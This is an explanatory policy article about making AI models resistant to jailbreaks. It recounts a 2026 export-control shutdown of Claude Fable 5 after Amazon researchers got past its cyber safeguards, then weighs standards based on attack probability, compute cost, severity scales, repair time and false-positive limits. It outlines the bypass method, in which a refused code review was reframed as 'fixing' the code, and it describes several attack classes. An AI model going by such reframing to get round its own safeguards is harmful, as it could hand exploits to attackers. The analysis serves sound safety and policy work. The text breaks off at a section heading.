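# Approximately Unjailbreakable AI Models: What Resistance to Jailbreaks Would Require

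## What a jailbreak is and how an unjailbreakable model came to be demanded

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to block. A safeguard is any measure against misuse of the model. Some safeguards are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, through filters that read requests and answers, rules about who may use the model, and monitoring of what users do with it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have used safeguards for years, and users have kept finding ways around them. Early models were trivial to jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

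For most of that time, the companies dealt with jailbreaks themselves. In June 2026, the US government forced a commercial model off the market over a reported jailbreak. According to press accounts, it wanted the model to stay off the market until it had safeguards that nobody could bypass.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for readers and instructs it never to reveal how a novel ends. A reader asks who committed the murder in a detective story, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The reader then asks for a letter of condolence to the murderer's family, and the reply names the murderer. This is a narrow jailbreak, a technique that unblocks one specific behaviour or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests. An example would be a paragraph that made the chatbot reveal any ending in the publisher's catalogue when pasted in front of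 a question.

Organisations distinguish the two differently. CNAS treats breadth as a scale from a single prompt, through many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls a jailbreak universal once it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, so a technique that unblocked all of a model's hacking skills and nothing else would count.

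Capability elicitation, which is easily confused with prompt injection, means getting a model to produce something dangerous while it follows its instructions as usual. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a line hidden in a web page that tells an AI assistant to forward its user's emails. The user wants the dangerous output in capability elicitation but is normally the victim of prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models at issue here assesses misuse and prompt injection separately. A good result on one is no assurance about the other, so the underlying model's score on an outside prompt injection benchmark, the best yet, is little evidence of how well it would resist a determined user. The dispute of June 2026 was about capability elicitation, because it concerned what users could get out of a model.

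### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are two configurations of one model with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model can do. Fable 5 was for the general public. It had classifiers, smaller automated systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. These covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier triggered, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was available only to the small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software.

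This arrangement relies heavily on the safeguards, because both versions have the dangerous skill. In one test reported in Anthropic's system card, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Mythos 5 with safeguards off succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would in effect have given anyone with an account access to Mythos 5.

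Anthropic said in its launch post that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before they were widely used. No outside tester had yet found one, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing.

### From the launch to the shutdown

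*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection. But relations were already bad. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and in the spring it had added about 50 organisations to the 111, many of them abroad, that the government had approved to use Mythos. One of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, worried officials who suspected it of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and part of the government's cybersecurity, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

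Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing the new model and found a way past its safeguards, which they reported to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

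A senior White House official said that the NSA had then verified Amazon's results, which the administration regarded as proof, according to We Got This Covered's retelling of Politico's reporting. The NSA published nothing about this review, so it is unclear whether the agency confirmed only that the technique worked, or also that it gave an attacker something new. Most of the later argument was about the second question.

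Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model ("begging them for hours", one said) and turned to export controls as a last resort. Anthropic's side says it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Neither side has released a record of the calls. The later events are undisputed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before either model could go to any place outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. Axios' *Scoop* reported these terms the same day. They also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

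This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground", since the powers it relied on were not written for systems the public uses over the internet.

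### What the Amazon report contained

Amazon did not publish its report, so the public knows it through people who have read it. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as fixing the code. They then turned its answers into scripts that tested the patches, working by hand and in several steps. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same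 answers to locate the flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June after more than two weeks of work on the evidence with the government and Amazon, reports that the technique led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The company's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), had mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and no demonstration. The omission matters somewhat because an exploit is further from ordinary repair work than a patch is.

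The finding matters less if weaker models can do the same tasks, so Anthropic ran the tasks on several. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit demonstration, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had unlocked only requests that are probably harmless and that the classifiers block as a precaution.

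The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the results have some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed the underlying research and agreed with Anthropic, TechSpot reported. Stamos also organised an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted, which about 100 security professionals had signed by the time *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) was published. The letter said that models of the Mythos class were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt defenders. The signatures are weak evidence about the report itself, though, because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read it.

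The government's case rested on more than these particular bugs. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. On that view, it doesn't matter that Haiku 4.5 can reproduce one demonstration. Anthropic had given the public a far stronger model with safeguards, somebody had found a way around them within three days, and the company, in the government's account, had dismissed the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that none of it would have happened had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access". This argument has some merit, because a retest showing that one jailbreak produced harmless output cannot show that the next will be as limited. But the argument would apply to any strong model with any known jailbreak, and Anthropic said on 12 June that applying such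 a standard to everyone would stop all new releases by the leading developers.

There were also reasons other than the jailbreak. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate concern that an organisation with Chinese links had already gained access to Mythos. Neither concern has much to do with how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks. The letter did not state which reason mattered most, and by Anthropic's account it gave no specifics.

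### The demand, and what the government settled for

On the Friday of the shutdown, officials asked Anthropic to fix the reported jailbreak or withdraw the models. Within days they were apparently asking for more. On 17 June WIRED published *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks. That May Not Be Possible*, and the next day Herrera and Nolan wrote that officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix.

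The government never published this demand, and its exact wording is unknown. Officials were milder in public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved". That description fits fixing one known bypass much better than making all bypasses impossible. The officials in the talks may have wanted different things, or press reports may have made a loosely worded request sound stricter than it was.

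Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a joint method for judging how dangerous a given jailbreak is. The NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury took part in the technical discussions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

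The redeployed version could still be jailbroken, and nobody claimed otherwise. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the fix, at least for this one technique, but right that it would weaken the model for defenders. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In the same post, the company repeated that making any model impervious to jailbreaks is probably impossible. In a statement carried by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos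 5*, Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not name any standard that the model had met.

### What US policy became

The word "approve" was new, since the executive order of 2 June, a week before the launch, had set up only a voluntary arrangement for developers to share their most advanced models with government agencies for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided licensing, which Sacks had opposed. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, judged that the export controls turned this voluntary review into required oversight. An administration official had already told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

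Anthropic accepted much of this in its terms of return. It promised designated agencies earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, so that government testers can try to break both before release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, to set aside computing power for government research, and to join the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had called for. The White House launched that clearinghouse in July, as Moussouris noted on her company's blog.

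The change also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell how well a model's safeguards must hold to satisfy officials.

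On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The first deadlines were set on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

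## What the standard could be, from no jailbreaks at all to a bounded risk

When Howard Lutnick approved the return of Fable 5, he named no standard that the model had met. The strictest possible standard, which officials reportedly asked for in June 2026, is that no jailbreak may work at all. Under other possible standards, some jailbreaks will work, but the developer has to keep a measurable risk below a limit. That risk can be measured by an attacker's chance of success, the resources needed to find a jailbreak, the harm that a jailbreak makes possible, or how long it stays usable.

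### The case for allowing no jailbreaks

Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep the public from using a capability that it would not give to everyone, while conceding that the safeguards would probably never stop every universal jailbreak. A supporter of the strict standard would call these positions inconsistent, because if one successful jailbreak can be catastrophic, a developer should not rely on safeguards that it expects people to get past.

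The strict standard of no jailbreaks at all makes most sense for harms that can't be undone. People accept locks that a skilled burglar can open because they can claim on insurance and fit a better lock after a burglary. Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants developers to publish their models, rejects the strict standard in general in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, but concedes much of the argument for it in biology. After an attack on software, the victim can detect the breach and patch the system, and the skill used to find a vulnerability also helps to fix it. A released pathogen can't be patched, the attacker needs to succeed only once, and designing a pathogen takes different skills from defending against one. Goertzel admits that neither open nor closed models make biological risk easy to handle.

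The developer knows the system best and profits from releasing it, while strangers bear most of the harm if the safeguards fail. It seems fair to require the developer to show that the model is safe, rather than require the government to produce a working attack first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would treat AI much as the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Government agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires, and independent examiners would check the safeguards from inside the companies. But the comparison only partly supports the strict standard. The rules for nuclear materials and pathogens put the burden of proof on the operator and require more protection where the hazard is greater, but they don't require the operator to eliminate all risk. Laboratories with the highest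 biosafety rating handle lethal viruses, and regulators license reactors whose chance of an accident is small but not zero.

The usual objection to the strict standard is that it would keep every current frontier model offline. Experts warned of this in June, according to Myle's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, and Anthropic said much the same. CNAS attributes the problem to machine learning itself, because a model learns the line between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples and never learns it perfectly.

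A supporter of the strict standard could accept this and keep the models offline. That would be consistent, but it would deprive defenders of the models and remove a reason to build better safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, compared four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. A rule that bans all four models would treat them all the same despite this difference.

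This reply does not defeat a narrower version of the strict standard. A government could apply the standard only to capabilities whose misuse would do enormous and irreversible harm, and a developer could comply by withholding those capabilities from the public. Someone would still have to decide which capabilities the standard covers and how good the safeguards must be for the rest.

### The chance that a campaign succeeds

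An attacker who fails once can try again, so Goertzel argues that any serious security claim has to cover a whole campaign, meaning all the attempts one attacker makes toward one goal. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All Q attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^Q, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

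1 − (1 − p)^Q

| Chance per attempt (p) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting past it within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000. To keep an attacker's chance of success over 10,000 attempts to 1%, the developer needs a filter that lets through only about one attempt in a million.

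Goertzel approximates the campaign's chance of success as Q times p, which is accurate only when the product is small. At a product of 0.01, the approximation gives 1%, which is almost exactly right. At a product of 1, it gives 100%, but the true figure is 63%. For 3,000 attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, it gives 3, which is the average number of successes, not a probability. Goertzel is still right that an attacker willing to make a few thousand attempts is nearly certain to get through.

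Published rates are far above one in a million. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons breaks each model. In November 2026 the figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical and 6.2% for biological weapons, and the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. These conversions are rough. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so they are probably better than a beginner's, and a break on one test question is far from a working weapon.

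Proving that a model had reached a rate of one in a million would also be hard. Testers would need about three million independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident of it. CNAS describes a round of red-teaming against Anthropic's defences, reported in January 2026, that produced no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. By the same calculation, that result rules out only rates above about 1 in 66,000, which would still allow a 14% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. The result also covers only universal jailbreaks, and the testers did find narrower ones.

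Real attempts are correlated, which can greatly change how many attackers succeed. Suppose one attacker in ten has a technique that works 1% of the time, and the other nine have techniques that never work. The average p is still one in a thousand. After 3,000 attempts each, the formula gives 95%, but only one attacker in ten will have succeeded, because the other nine gain nothing by repeating techniques that never work. The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the one attacker with a working technique is almost certain to succeed and can then pass it to the others.

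Automated attacks also use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, so p rises during the campaign, and a rate measured on first attempts is too low. Unlike the exact formula, Goertzel's shortcut, Q times p, gives an upper bound however the attempts are correlated, because the chance of at least one success cannot exceed the sum of the chances of the separate attempts. For the bound to hold, p must be the average over the whole campaign, including the later and better attempts. Developers can lower the bound by reducing Q, for instance by closing accounts that send a string of blocked requests.

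Even for a single prompt, p is difficult to measure. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a dangerous answer the next time. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) fixed different openings for a model's answer and sampled many continuations from each. They found that a model could produce risky continuations even when its answer had looked safe. A tester who marks one answer per prompt as pass or fail would miss these, but an attacker who keeps asking might find them. They also found that the strongest attacks before a defence were not always the strongest after it, so a developer can't assume that an old ranking of threats still holds after an update.

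Another difficulty is that harm often takes several answers. Goertzel points out that 200 prompts may do damage together when none of them does any alone, in which case a per-prompt p is close to meaningless. A per-prompt p can also overstate the risk. If a project needs five forbidden answers, each needs its own jailbreak, and the attacker has a 63% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is only about 10%. A universal jailbreak would supply all five at once, which is a large part of why developers worry more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

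A limit per campaign also leaves out the number of campaigns. If 100 attackers each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%. A popular model may attract far more than 100 attackers, so a regulator concerned with the total risk would have to estimate how many people are trying, and nobody knows that number well. The limit also treats every success as equal, whether the attacker gets a paragraph from a textbook or a new exploit.

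### The cost of finding a jailbreak

An attacker who tries every key will eventually find the right one for nearly any cipher in practical use. Cryptographers don't regard this as a flaw as long as the search would take far more computing power than anyone has. They call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) proposes the same measure for language models. It criticizes the usual measure, the attack success rate, for treating all attempts as requiring equal effort. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, both have an attack success rate of 100% over ten attempts, although the second took ten times the effort to break.

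They measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The total for an attack includes running the target model, the judge that decides whether the answer was harmful, and any other model that helps write the prompts. They then plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the average computation spent against the share of harmful requests that have succeeded for each number of attempts allowed.

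They summarise each curve with two figures. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation spent by the time half of the requests have succeeded. It is infinite if the attack doesn't reach that point within the budget. The average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation spent, and it indicates how much risk the attacker achieves with little computation. Good safeguards make the first figure high and the second low.

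The experiments covered ten models and three classes of attack, with at most ten attempts per request. The class that needs the fewest resources wraps the request in ready-made disguises. Another uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal. The gradient-based class needs the most resources. It calculates prompts from a model's internal parameters, so the attacker needs direct access to a model, but can prepare the prompts on an open model and try them on a closed one.

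Model size affected some attacks much more than others. Between the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold for the gradient-based attack, from 20 trillion to 400 trillion operations. For the ready-made disguises, it rose less than threefold, from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion, and the success rate after ten attempts fell only from 99% to 94%. Part of the twentyfold rise occurred because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes more compute even if the model is no better at refusing.

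More training did not always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four stages of one model, Tulu 3. Under the ready-made disguises, the raw model reached 50% risk after 9.2 trillion operations. Training on example conversations raised that to 52.4 trillion, but two later stages, meant to make the model more useful, lowered it to 40.9 and then 25.7 trillion. A developer that tested the model only after the example conversations would have overestimated the safeguards of the version it released.

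Their test of a model with dedicated safety training shows why relying on a single attack is risky. The training raised the cost of the two cheaper classes of attack, but the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 36% of requests to 67%. Costs within one model also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so an average over all categories would be the wrong measure for a regulator who cares mainly about biological weapons.

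All ten models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and were attacked without separate classifiers in place, so the absolute costs are weak evidence about a product like Fable 5. The method should carry over better than the numbers, though an attacker using a hosted model pays the provider's prices rather than the cost of the computation. For this reason, FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. The leaderboard comes with a proposed minimum standard, made up only of defences that other developers already use.

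A cost standard doesn't account for what happens after a jailbreak is found. Once a specialist team publishes a jailbreak that took 1,000 hours to find, others can use it without repeating the work. The limit also has to suit the attacker, since $50,000 would deter a bored teenager but not a military intelligence service. Any estimate of the cost is also based on the best attack known so far. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work in which attacks designed for particular defences got past 12 of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported almost no failures.

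### How serious a jailbreak is

Software security has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10, which helps organisations decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people need a standard way to discuss the severity of a security problem that will never be fully solved. Anthropic's dispute with the government over the Amazon finding gave the company a more immediate reason to want such a standard.

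In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores along four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
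- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets zero.

Capability gain is graded first, and if it is zero, the grade is CJS-0. It refers to skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization refers to skill in using language models, so a technique might help only novice hackers yet require a lot of experience with chatbots. Low-quality output lowers the capability gain. For example, if the model reports 50 possible flaws and only an expert could tell which three are real, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

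The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. A jailbreak that exposed one devastating flaw in widely used software might get low scores for everything except capability gain, so the total could understate its severity. Anthropic therefore lets graders raise the final level, for example when a single output is dangerous enough by itself or when no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

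The baseline is the most contentious part. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that got the same answer today would have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0.

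This makes sense for a single jailbreak, because an attacker gains nothing from information that is already public, but over several years it could let risk build up. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses the same choice for risk assessments in general. The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back a developer whose rivals take fewer precautions, while a moving baseline may permit "risk creep". If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, each looks acceptable, but the total increase can be very large. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which might well include a rival's model with poor safeguards, so the least careful developer could lower everyone's scores.

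If graders accepted Anthropic's own retests on weaker models, the Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0. That rating would not have addressed the concern of officials who worried about the next jailbreak of a Mythos-level model, because a known jailbreak's severity score is no evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

CNAS proposed four axes on 26 June, about a week before Anthropic's draft. They partly overlap with Anthropic's axes.

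| Aspect of the jailbreak | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what it unblocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Length and kind of interaction | No separate axis | Depth |
| Effort needed to use it in an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Number of people who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS's depth axis measures whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation, or long tasks that the model carries out by itself. The lack of a similar measure seems a real gap in Anthropic's draft. A jailbreak that stops working after one answer is much less useful to a hacker than one that lasts through a whole break-in, although a grader could count some of the difference under capability gain. Anthropic pays more attention to the work that remains after the jailbreak succeeds.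 Its scale covers only hacking, while CNAS's axes apply to any subject.

The larger difference is that CNAS wants the government to grade jailbreaks and respond according to the result. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and judge its severity. A mild case might call for a patch, and a worse one for identity checks or taking the model off the market. The government could also help likely victims directly by strengthening the systems that the jailbreak puts at risk. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes, so two officials could rate the same jailbreak differently.

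*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system, modelled on CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. This may lead to a common scale across the industry, which would stop each developer from grading its own failures by its own rules, but the graders would still have to agree on the baseline.

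### How long a jailbreak keeps working

A developer that cannot prevent every jailbreak can still try to catch each one quickly. This was Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5, and it matches how companies handle flaws in ordinary software. Such a standard might require the developer to detect a serious jailbreak within a day of its first use and block it within a week. The harm would depend on how many people could use the jailbreak before it was blocked, and for what.

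The clock is hard to define. It could start when an attacker first uses the technique, when the developer notices, or when an outsider reports it. Only the first measures the real exposure, and nobody can observe it while the jailbreak remains secret. If the clock starts with a report, a developer could improve its record by disputing the report. Gleave, drawing on experience leading FAR.AI, describes something close to this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*: developers listen to reports but contest the severity, set their own timetables for repairs, and do not guarantee that they will act. A deadline would therefore need a severity scale applied by someone other than the developer.

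A tight deadline would also encourage cruder repairs that interfere with harmless requests, as Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report did with coding. Rapid repair is weak protection in biology, because an attacker who already has the answer keeps it when the jailbreak is closed a day later. It suits harms that require continued access to the model, such as a long hacking campaign in which the attacker needs the model at every step.

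### A limit on refusals

A model that refuses every request is useless, but it meets all of these standards, including the strict one. An attacker has no chance of success regardless of resources, no jailbreak unblocks anything, and the developer never has to fix one. Any standard for resisting jailbreaks therefore also needs to limit false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block.

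Developers can stop more jailbreaks by blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing exploits, low-risk dual use such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses such as debugging. It aims to block the first two, but it also blocks many requests in the third and some in the fourth as a safety margin, because harmful requests can look like harmless ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A standard that counted only jailbreaks would reward developers for widening the margin further, however many harmless requests they blocked.

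Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it could catch. An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate in one field. If security work makes up 2% of all requests and the classifier blocks half of it, those blocks amount to only 1% of all requests, but people who defend software lose half of what they wanted from the model. The limit on false positives should therefore apply to harmless requests in the same field as the dangerous ones.

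Some public measures now count both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such index in December. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. Users can compare models with it, but an average across subjects cannot show that a particular model is safe enough to release.

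*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is a more detailed proposal for biology. It makes seven recommendations. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, along with the rate of false positives on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards, and explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings.

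GovAI wants a separate judgment for each way a company offers a model, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an extreme example, and a single grade for both would mean very little. The requirements would also become stricter as a model becomes more helpful for biological work, even before it reaches the next official capability tier. This would counter some of the gradual increase in risk that a moving baseline allows.

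The report also sketches how to combine the results into "safeguard levels", each indicating whether protection is adequate against a particular kind of attacker. This is the least finished part of the proposal. GovAI acknowledges that current tests cover the model's own safeguards much more than access rules or monitoring after release, so a level would depend partly on measures that nobody yet tests well. GovAI also recommends looser restrictions for vetted scientists whose legitimate work the filters would block, with closer oversight in exchange. The acceptable false positive rate could then be different for the general public and for a vaccine laboratory.

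## The case for layered filters that make jailbreaks expensive

Anthropic and OpenAI both release models that they expect somebody to jailbreak, and they defend the decision in similar ways. Anthropic calls its approach to Fable 5 "defense in depth". It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, puts classifiers around it, restricts who can use the less protected version, and searches past traffic for signs of misuse. None of these measures is perfect, but an attacker has to get past all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists nearly the same layers.

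The companies expect a serious jailbreak to take so much skilled work that most attackers give up or turn to something easier. They also expect the developer to have time to repair it before many people use it. Anthropic predicts many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and hopes that it and its partners will find the major ones before criminals do. This approach could meet a standard based on how much work a jailbreak takes or how quickly developers repair it, but it could never meet the strict standard of no jailbreaks at all.

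Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose the model's training stops 90% of attempts and the classifiers stop 95% of the rest, so one attempt in 200 gets through. But if every prompt that gets past the model's training also gets past the classifiers, the classifiers add nothing, and one attempt in ten gets through. Real systems fall between these cases.

### Training the model to refuse

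Developers use examples of dangerous requests to train a model to decline them. This layer used to be weak on its own. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which included many of the most effective attacks then known. Without classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of them.

OpenAI has since put a lot of work into this layer. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the result does not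 depend only on attacks that Astra had been trained against.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that hold a conversation, read the model's answers and change tactics. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This comes closer to measuring a sustained attack than a single refusal rate does, and Astra did better on it than OpenAI's earlier models. The company ran all these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one hostile prompt in twelve works on the bare model, so OpenAI still needs the other layers.

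### Classifiers that learn from written rules

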